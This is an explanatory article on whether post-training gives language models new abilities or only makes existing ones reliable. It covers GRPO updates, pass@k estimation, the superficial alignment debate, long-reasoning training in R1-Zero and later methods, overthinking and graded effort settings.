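# How post-training adds to what language models can do: longer search, self-testing, tool use and recovery from failure

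## What post-training is and how a new ability is told from a new style

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. Before post-training, the model is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Post-training turns it into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and writes programs that run. Developers do this mainly by showing the model example responses to imitate, or by letting it make its own attempts and rewarding the successful ones. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

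Post-training was long described as the stage that gave a model a helpful tone, a tidy layout and a habit of refusing harmful requests. It now takes up much more of the computing power used by large AI companies. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several openly documented models, reproduces an estimate by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use theirs. Post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% of the total in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7% (the later quarters are estimates). These shares don't show whether post-training changes which problems a model can solve, or only how often and how presentably it solves them, because making an existing ability dependable might take as much computing power as adding a new one.

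### One problem, before and after

A base model treats a question such as "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" as the opening of a document. It may continue with the answer, or just as well with the second question of a quiz, because many web pages look like that.

In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert compares two kinds of answer from post-trained models. A standard model lists the first eight primes and gives their sum, 77. A reasoning model writes out its working first. It starts from 2, accepts 3, rejects 4 because 4 is 2×2, and later adds the primes one at a time (5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58, 77) before boxing 77 as its final answer.

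Some of the differences from the base model, such as staying on the question and putting the answer in a box, are plainly style. The running totals are harder to classify. They look like style, but they also make each step an easier sum, because the model reads the previous total when it produces the next one. Adding the primes below 20 is too easy a problem to show whether this habit adds ability, since a decent base model will sometimes produce 77 anyway. Telling a new ability from a new style takes harder problems, many attempts, and a careful definition of "can solve".

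### The stages, in the order a model meets them

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of their training, including the data. Training begins with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and throughout this stage the model's task is to predict the next token (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

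Mid-training keeps the same task but changes the training text. Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens lean towards mathematics, code and question answering, and its developers included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Each prompt now comes with a response, and training raises the probability of that response token by token. The response can come from a person or a stronger model, and a few thousand solutions from a stronger model teach much more than style. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, then goes through preference tuning, which trains it to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt.

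The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own attempts instead of copying a given response, and a program scores them. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the two standard examples. For the primes problem, the program extracts the boxed answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches 77 and 0 otherwise. For a request to write a Fibonacci function, the program runs the function and tests, for example, that the tenth value is 55. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to produce attempts like those that succeeded, and the cycle repeats. Lambert notes that SFT usually makes one or two passes over its data, while RLVR may make hundreds or thousands over the same few problems.

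For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, training up to and including the long-document stage took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and the later stages took about 9 days. The stages vary between models. For R1-Zero, a well-known experiment from January 2025, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

People also disagree on where the base model ends. Ettinger and colleagues use the term for the model after mid-training and the long-document stage. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training. This matters because a "base model" that solves an olympiad problem once in fifty tries may be able to do so only because its mid-training data included worked reasoning. Researchers who use that model as their starting point will attribute its success to pretraining.

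### One update, step by step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used way to carry out the reward step. It scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

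advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A successful attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failed one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive scores and six negative ones sum to zero. Older methods train a second network to predict how well the model should do on a problem, then compare each result with that prediction. GRPO compares each result with the group's average instead.

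The update then raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six failed ones, in proportion to these scores. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the decisive step, and a correct first line in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the rest. This crude method works because, averaged across thousands of groups, steps that tend to lead to right answers gain more probability than they lose. When an attempt includes tool calls, trainers normally leave the tool's output out of the update because the model did not write that text. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) follows this practice.

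Two mechanisms keep the training steps small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction since the model made the attempts. The original version also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and β sets its strength. Many RLVR runs on mathematics remove this penalty by setting β to zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect, which Lambert describes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When nearly all attempts at a question fail, or nearly all succeed, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes has an advantage of +1. Without the division, these would be 0.875 and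 0.5.

### Groups that teach nothing

At least one attempt has to succeed, however, for the model to learn from a problem. If all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same is true if all eight succeed. If training includes a penalty for drift, the model is still pulled back towards the reference copy, but that has nothing to do with the problem.

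Mehta and colleagues calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is 43% of groups at a success rate of 10%, and 66% at 5%. The table extends the calculation to other success rates and adds the chance of at least one success in 8 and in 256 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with no signal | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 256 |
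|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 1% | 92% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

In the 1% row, the model will very probably succeed at least once in 256 attempts. But a training run that samples eight attempts at a time will learn nothing from the problem on 92% of its visits. Sampling 64 attempts at a time only lowers that to 53%.

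Lambert lists two common ways developers work around this. Before training, they keep only problems that the model solves perhaps 20 to 80% of the time, and during training, they throw out uniform groups and sample others to fill the batch. Some developers use rewards that give partial credit. The filtering is sensible, but it removes the problems the model never solves, and a claim of new ability would rest on those. A pass/fail reward can make an occasional success common, but if the model never solves a problem, any improvement on it has to come from elsewhere, such as skills it learns on easier problems.

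### Counting success over many attempts

The last two columns of the table show pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the true success rate p is known and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if p is 1% and k is 256, pass@k is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The obvious move is to put c/n in place of p, but that gives estimates that are too low on average. The standard estimator, which Lambert's lecture also gives, avoids the problem:

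pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of selections that contain no success. With the eight attempts from before, two of them correct, and k set to 4, there are 70 possible selections. Of these, 15 contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The obvious method would have given 68%. When fewer than k attempts failed, every selection includes a success, so the estimate is 100%.

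A benchmark score averages this over many problems, and two very different models can have the same average at k = 1. Suppose one model solves a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, while another solves every problem one time in ten. Both score 10% at pass@1, but at pass@256 the first still scores 10% and the second scores practically 100%. Training the second model to succeed every time would raise its pass@1 from 10% to 100% and barely change its pass@256. This is why the measure matters so much to the argument about post-training, and why it drew attention when researchers reported that base models often catch up with their post-trained versions at large k.

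Pass@k overstates a model's ability when the checker looks only at the final answer, because lucky guesses also count. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right once in a thousand attempts, and 256 guesses include the right answer 23% of the time. Success at large k on such problems is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless someone reads the working. A program that has to pass a good set of hidden tests is much less likely to succeed by luck.

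### The case that it is all style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known statement of the view that post-training adds little to a model's abilities, under the name "superficial alignment hypothesis": "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, post-training teaches the model which format to use when it talks to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, which can be tested.

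"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. The researchers picked 750 pairs from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves in a consistent helpful tone. Crowd workers compared the model's responses with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated its response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

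This was a striking result for 2023, and it holds up for what the test measured. The prompts came from a Reddit forum and from the researchers' own interests. The judges picked the response they preferred, rather than marking answers to a set of mathematics problems right or wrong.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. On the GSM8K test, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. They then asked GPT-4o to judge the same answers with LIMA's own comparison prompt. GPT-4o, in effect judging style, preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second copy's 0.24% of the time, even though the first copy was usually wrong.

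GPT-4o also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling through 1,000 examples and up to the full training set of about 7,500. Formatting evidently improves at a different speed from reasoning and arithmetic, so on a test that cannot separate them, learning will appear to be over once the format is right.

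This refutes the claim that post-training is about format and that a handful of examples is enough to get its full benefit. It is much weaker evidence against the other half of the hypothesis, that the ability comes from pretraining. A defender of that view can reply that a thousand worked solutions are still almost nothing beside trillions of tokens, so they must have elicited arithmetic the model had already learned. The dispute then depends on what it means for an ability to be "in" a model, which the original hypothesis did not define.

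### Measuring how much has to be added

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen et al., 2025) offers one definition of superficial knowledge, which is whatever a model can gain when training changes only its output layer, the final step that turns internal activity into token probabilities. Training only this layer was not enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K.

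Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, look beyond the output layer. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, when the program can use the model's weights without counting them towards its length. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small file of changes to the weights, all of which have a size in bits. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model.

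The programs are tiny. The unmodified pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of around 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Grade-school mathematics can't fit into 545 bytes, so nearly all of it must have come from the model.

In their second experiment, Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare the same models at different stages of training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the best GSM8K score that any of their methods could reach was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took about 5 million bits. After post-training, adding more than about ten thousand bits barely changed the score. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that post-training makes it reachable with few bits.

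That is probably the strongest form of the modest view so far, but one result may not fit it. SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K before post-training with any program the researchers tried, and 82.8% after it. Post-training appears to have added those 24 points, but there are two other possible explanations. The researchers point out that both models saw GSM8K training problems during post-training. Also, the method can show that a short program exists but can't show that none does, so a better search might have found one that got SmolLM3 to 82.8% without post-training. Neither explanation has been confirmed, and GSM8K is an easy test by current standards.

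A later experiment by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, complicates the idea of "style". They started with a base model of one billion parameters that solved 22% of GSM8K test problems in a single attempt. They fine-tuned copies on sets of solutions in which between 10% and 100% contained injected errors, then ran GRPO on each copy. When a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, the model scored 43.6% after SFT on correct solutions and averaged 13.8% after SFT on fully corrupted ones. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption, so the quality of the reasoning in the SFT examples no longer affected the score much.

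The model had not yet learned the layout. GRPO with no SFT beforehand reached only 35%. When Misra and colleagues first trained the model on eight three-line examples with the right format but wrong arithmetic (one adds 655 and 115 and gets 26), GRPO raised it to 69.3%. The examples can't have taught the model any mathematics, but they taught it where to put its working, and GRPO's reward could then improve its answers. In this small model, format determined how much ability the later training brought out, so it is odd to call format superficial. The result comes from one model on one set of problems, and larger models may already have the layout from mid-training.

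Lambert takes a position between the camps. He holds that post-training mostly draws out and amplifies behaviour latent in the base model, but he rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because this behaviour goes well beyond style. He points out that a base model trained by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learns to write out its reasoning in full and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. He also cites a small open model whose average score on his team's evaluations rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of its pretraining unchanged. He grants that models can learn new skills during post-training, but writes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

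### Three meanings of "can do"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "can solve" for different measurements. One meaning is that a model will probably solve a problem in one attempt, which is what users care about and what pass@1 measures. Hardly anyone disputes that post-training routinely adds abilities in this sense.

A model can also be said to solve a problem if at least one of many attempts succeeds. This definition is useful for studying where an ability came from, because it counts things the model does rarely. It is less useful to a user, who has to find the one good attempt among 256. A test suite makes that easy, but legal arguments and medical opinions have no such test, so the good attempt may be of little use.

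In the remaining sense, what a model can do is what it gets done within a fixed budget of computing and tools, however it divides that budget. Counting attempts leaves out how much computing each one uses. If a base model writes 500 tokens per attempt, 256 attempts come to 128,000 tokens, and a reasoning model can use as many in a single long attempt. Comparing the two at equal k would then favour the reasoning model, while comparing its single attempt with the base model's 256 would be about fair. Tools matter even more. Summing all the primes below 200,000 is very tedious by hand but trivial for a model that can run a few lines of Python.

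The budget also includes the harness, the program that supplies the model's tools, returns their results and ends the run. Scores can differ even when the harness is nominally the same. Mehta and colleagues ran an untrained checkpoint on a coding benchmark of 113 tasks and got 26.5%, while the public leaderboard gave 31.0% for the same checkpoint and harness. A four-point gain attributed to training could therefore reflect this kind of variation instead.

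### What a model can reach

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so any base model can, in the literal sense, write a proof of any provable theorem. Because this sense of "can" excludes no output, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, replace it with "accessible support", the behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training.

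One account describes a model's behaviours as a landscape. Basins hold behaviours the model produces reliably, and tails hold those it rarely produces in one attempt but does produce over many. Results behind barriers depend on a long run of unlikely intermediate steps, as in extended reasoning or tool use, and beyond those are results the model has no practical route to at all. In this account, elicitation is training that shifts probability among behaviours within reach, while capability creation, more commonly called capability expansion, is training that changes what is within reach. Neither is tied to a particular method. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can introduce behaviour that the base model almost never shows, and reinforcement learning may only make a familiar behaviour frequent.

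Elicitation alone can greatly raise a model's success rate. When training maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the base model, the ideal result gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.2. Before rescaling, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. The odds of success rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, which takes the success rate from 1% to 60%, even though training has only made existing solutions more common.

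The argument depends on the penalty, which many current training runs have dropped. Without it, the formula sets no limit on how far probability can move, and the practical limit on training is whether a success ever appears in a group. Li and Liu also run no experiments, and they offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single way to measure it.

The barrier cases also show that the line between the two categories can depend on whether we measure single steps or the whole task. Suppose a task has twenty steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task in 0.08% of attempts, so 256 attempts will most likely all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the rate for the whole task rises to 12%, about 150 times higher. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could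 already do, but the model will now probably complete within eight attempts a task that it would probably have failed in all 256 before.

Both descriptions are correct, so a claim about new ability has to specify the unit being judged and the number of attempts allowed. In the usual definitions, elicitation makes a model reliable at something the base model already does occasionally within a feasible number of attempts, while capability expansion lets it solve a problem that the base model does not solve in a stated, large number of attempts. The distinction depends heavily on that stated number. If a base model fails 256 times out of 256, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. At a rate just under that, another few hundred attempts would probably produce a solution.

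## Longer search within a single attempt

Language models commonly reason without revisiting earlier steps, so if one step is wrong, the next builds on it and the attempt fails. A model does better if it uses its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, to search for a solution. It proposes a step, judges whether the step helps, and then either continues or backtracks, returning to an earlier point to try something else.

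The model searches by writing because the text serves as its memory, as the running totals did in the sum of primes. Once it has written "that gives 55, which is too high", it is less likely to continue as if 55 were fine.

### A puzzle with a dead end

In the number game Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A written search for the answer might run like this:

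1. Start with the large numbers: 25 + 30 = 55.
2. That is 23 too high. Subtracting 3 × 4 only gets down to 43, and dividing by 3 or 4 overshoots. Give up on 55.
3. Work back from the target: 32 = 8 × 4, so it is enough to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
4. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8.
5. Check: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, and each number appears once.

There are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers two at a time with these operations, so an ordinary program can try them all. A language model writes out only a few, and it has to detect when one has failed.

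Suppose each approach to a problem works 20% of the time, independently of the others. A model that stops after its first approach succeeds in 20% of attempts. A model that recognises failure and tries up to five approaches succeeds in 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of attempts. That equals the first model's pass@5, but the second model needs only one attempt, and nobody has to pick out the correct answer afterwards. It can also do better than five separate attempts, because it can read what it has already ruled out. The calculation assumes that the model can recognise failure, which is easy in Countdown and much harder in a long proof.

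### Length and accuracy rise together

OpenAI made this kind of reasoning widely known in 2024 with its o1 model. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Two plots show o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, one against computing power used in training and the other against computing power used at test time. Both plots put computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor. OpenAI did not disclose the training method.

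DeepSeek gave a much fuller account in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and a revised version later appeared in *Nature*. The company trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO. It prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following that layout, so it did not directly favour long reasoning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

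R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, the score was 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes 71.0%, the single-attempt score given in the first version of DeepSeek's report. As the score rose, the average response grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. These scores are out of date by late 2026, but much of the later research on long reasoning starts from this run.

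Score and length rose together during training, but that doesn't show which one drove the other. A change DeepSeek made in the middle of the run is better evidence. It capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap. Score and length both jumped at that point, so the higher cap evidently helped. Part of the jump in score may simply be because fewer attempts hit the cap before giving an answer, since those attempts earn nothing for correctness.

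### How a reward for right answers lengthens reasoning

A model that rechecks its work in 10% of its attempts might succeed in 40% of those attempts and 20% of the others. Rechecks would then appear in 18% of its successful attempts, so training it to imitate only its successes would raise the share of attempts with a recheck from 10% to 18%. Three more rounds would raise it to 31%, 47% and then 64%, because the odds of a recheck double each round. GRPO also increases the share, but in smaller steps. Rechecking takes extra text, so the average attempt gets longer even though the training doesn't reward length directly.

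Something like this seems to have happened in R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports that the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the word often marks points where the model reconsiders. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, the model reached a fourth-degree polynomial by repeatedly squaring, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and started again from the original equation.

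However, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-V3-Base, given 500 competition problems, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and similar self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. They also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

### Why one model improved and another stalled

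If reward only reinforces habits that already appear in successful attempts, a model without those habits should gain little. Gandhi and colleagues tested this on Countdown with two base models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose sharply. It finished at about 60%, while Llama reached about 30%.

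Gandhi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini label four behaviours in the models' reasoning. Verification means checking a result, as in step 5 of the puzzle above, and backtracking means giving up a failing approach, as in step 2. Subgoal setting breaks the problem into smaller ones, and backward chaining works from the target towards the given numbers; step 3 does both. Before training began, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

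To test whether this difference caused the gap, the researchers taught Llama the missing habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours and fine-tuned Llama on them, a step they call priming. When the examples included backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen. In a model primed with all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more frequent during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became less frequent.

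Two controls support this result. One used priming examples with an empty chain of thought, and the other used examples with a chain of the usual length filled with placeholder tokens. Llama ended at about 30 to 35% with either, roughly where it ended without priming, so extra tokens alone did not help.

The researchers also primed Llama with solutions that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers, and it performed as well as when primed with correct solutions. Llama therefore learned how to search from the examples, and the reward then reinforced the searches that worked. Misra and colleagues later found something similar in school mathematics, where examples with the right layout but wrong arithmetic prepared a small model for GRPO.

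Priming on Countdown solutions might teach habits specific to Countdown, so the team also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web text, chosen because it contained the four behaviours. After reinforcement learning, this version matched Qwen, while a version trained on the same amount of text with few such behaviours improved little. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from mathematical pretraining collections, so a base model may learn little of either by default.

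The experiments cover only two small models and one puzzle, and Gandhi and colleagues say that other tasks may require other habits. Within those limits, the experiments provide causal evidence that the R1-Zero curves could not. The Llama result also fits poorly with the view that reward training only reveals abilities learned in pretraining. Llama could already do the arithmetic, but it needed brief imitation training before reward training could turn that arithmetic into a working search.

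### The objection that the formula itself adds length

Liu and colleagues proposed that part of the growth is an artifact of the original GRPO formula, which divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its length in tokens. In a group of eight attempts with two successes, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.00116 per token for a 500-token attempt, but only −0.000116 per token for a 5,000-token attempt. Training therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

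*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis. In its experiments, a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, which is consistent with the incorrect responses causing the drift.

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both cases, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was no less accurate overall. The researchers also found the same division by length in each of five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an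 older algorithm.

So when accuracy has stopped rising, growing response length is poor evidence of deeper reasoning. Training guides now treat that pattern as a sign of a problem, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO to fix it. The RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* lists models, including Magistral and MiMo, whose developers changed the normalization in their own way.

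The objection doesn't account for the growth in length that accompanies better scores, because length still rose with reward after the correction. It is also unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero the objection explains. The formula in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and doesn't divide by length, though the printed formula may leave out details of the code.

### Forcing a model to continue

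If longer reasoning helps, one could lengthen it without training on a reward, by preventing the model from stopping. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, using 1,000 hard questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the answers in those examples were correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the reasoning process.

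At test time, whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaced the marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and produces the end marker. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, spells out the word and finds three.

Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%, and forced continuation raised it further to 56.7%, a gain of two problems on the 30-problem exam. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, continuation added 0.4 points, which is also two problems. The benefit flattened out at six forced continuations, and with too many the model fell into repetitive loops.

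*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that the smooth upward curve in this work comes mainly from the other half of the method, which cuts the reasoning short. A model does badly when it has to stop early, so raising the token limit improves its score until it reaches the length it would have reached on its own. Beyond that point the results were erratic. The score rose when the program added a fourth "Wait" and fell when it added a fifth.

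Most of the gain in the s1 experiment thus came from training on examples of long reasoning. Forcing the model to continue lets it search longer, but doesn't make it better at identifying which step might be wrong or choosing what to try next.

### Giving some tokens more credit

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIPO* that reasoning length levels off in ordinary training because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Their method, developed in Alibaba's Qwen team, adjusts the advantage token by token.

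For each token, the method adds up how much the log probabilities of that token and the ones after it have changed since the model wrote the attempt. A later token's weight in the sum halves with every 32 tokens of distance. The method then raises e to this sum and multiplies the token's advantage by the result, which is kept between 1 and 1.2 in the main experiment. A sum of 0.1 increases the advantage by about 10.5%. A sum of 0.3 would increase it by 35%, but the upper limit holds the increase to 20%. A negative sum leaves the advantage unchanged. If a token opens a passage the model is becoming more likely to write, the method reinforces it more strongly when the attempt succeeded and penalizes it more strongly when the attempt failed.

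The experiment compared FIPO with DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, on the same public data and the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had no earlier training on synthetic long reasoning. Average length levelled off at about 4,000 tokens under DAPO but passed 10,000 under FIPO. Neither method divides by the length of the individual attempt, so the bias that Liu and colleagues found can't account for the difference.

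| Score | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2024, FIPO | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, FIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (average of 32) | 50% | 56% | 38% | 43% |
| Most common answer of 32 | 60% | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| At least one success in 32 | 80% | 83% | 63% | 67% |

The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* describes how the reasoning changed during training. At first the model wrote outlines with no real mathematics and a made-up answer. Then it learned to follow one line of reasoning and stop at the first result. The DAPO model did not progress beyond this stage. The FIPO model later began checking its result by a second method, for example by switching from algebra to geometry, and eventually worked through the derivation several times.

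The longer attempts seem to use tokens more efficiently. The DAPO model needs 32 attempts of about 4,000 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens, to reach 60% on the 2024 exam by majority vote. The FIPO model gets 56% from a single attempt of roughly 10,000 tokens. But the scores in the bottom row of the table change by only 3 or 4 points, which is about one problem on a 30-problem exam. Ma and colleagues themselves conclude that reinforcement learning without outside knowledge or tools mostly improves how the model uses what it already knows.

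They tested the method only on mathematics. They also report a peak of 58%, but that was the highest score in a run they were tracking on the same exam, so 56% is the safer figure. Their claim to have beaten OpenAI's o1-mini depends on a score of about 56% for that model, but Muennighoff and colleagues list its score as 70%.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

When a model reconsiders its answer, it may change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose that reconsidering corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. On problems where the model is initially right 40% of the time, reconsidering raises its accuracy to 54%. On problems where it is initially right 80% of the time, it loses 8 points and gains 6, ending at 78%. Reconsidering therefore helps on the harder problems but hurts on the easier ones. Developers often call this overthinking, a term that also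 covers simply wasting tokens.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) measures this in current models, which commonly let users choose how much reasoning to pay for. Across four benchmarks, which included long tasks with tools, higher effort could raise overall accuracy, but a model often failed at higher effort on tasks it had solved at lower effort. Some of these reversals would happen by chance, since two runs at the same setting also differ. On easy tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

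Users can't easily tell when they have overpaid, because a successful run doesn't show whether a cheaper one would have worked. The study proposes starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a verified failure, which requires a way to verify failure. This approach matched or beat always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models.

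### Training one model to several effort levels

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came in three sizes, each with roughly five or six effort settings (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). Some earlier models had a simple switch in the prompt that turned long thinking on or off. A graded setting requires more elaborate training, which several developers have described for their own models.

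Training usually puts an effort value in the prompt and a penalty for tokens in the reward. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an effort scale from 1 to 100, with a penalty that falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. Attempts are compared only with others at the same effort level, so a short attempt at low effort isn't compared with a long one at high effort.

For example, a longer search might add 15,000 tokens and raise the chance of success from 60% to 80%. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the extra search adds 0.2 points on average before any penalty for length. At low effort, the penalty might be 0.02 points per thousand tokens, or 0.3 points for the search, so the model learns to leave it out. At high effort, the penalty might be 0.004 points per thousand tokens, or 0.06 points for the search, so the model learns to do it. The model trains on a limited number of effort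 levels, but users can also request values in between. DeepSeek's public service offers three presets, with "low" set at 50 and "high" at 75.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) bases the length penalty on how hard the problem is for the model instead of on the user's request. For correct attempts, it multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on that problem, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a correct attempt at a problem the model solves 10% of the time receives a tenth of the full penalty, so the model can think longer on problems it often fails.

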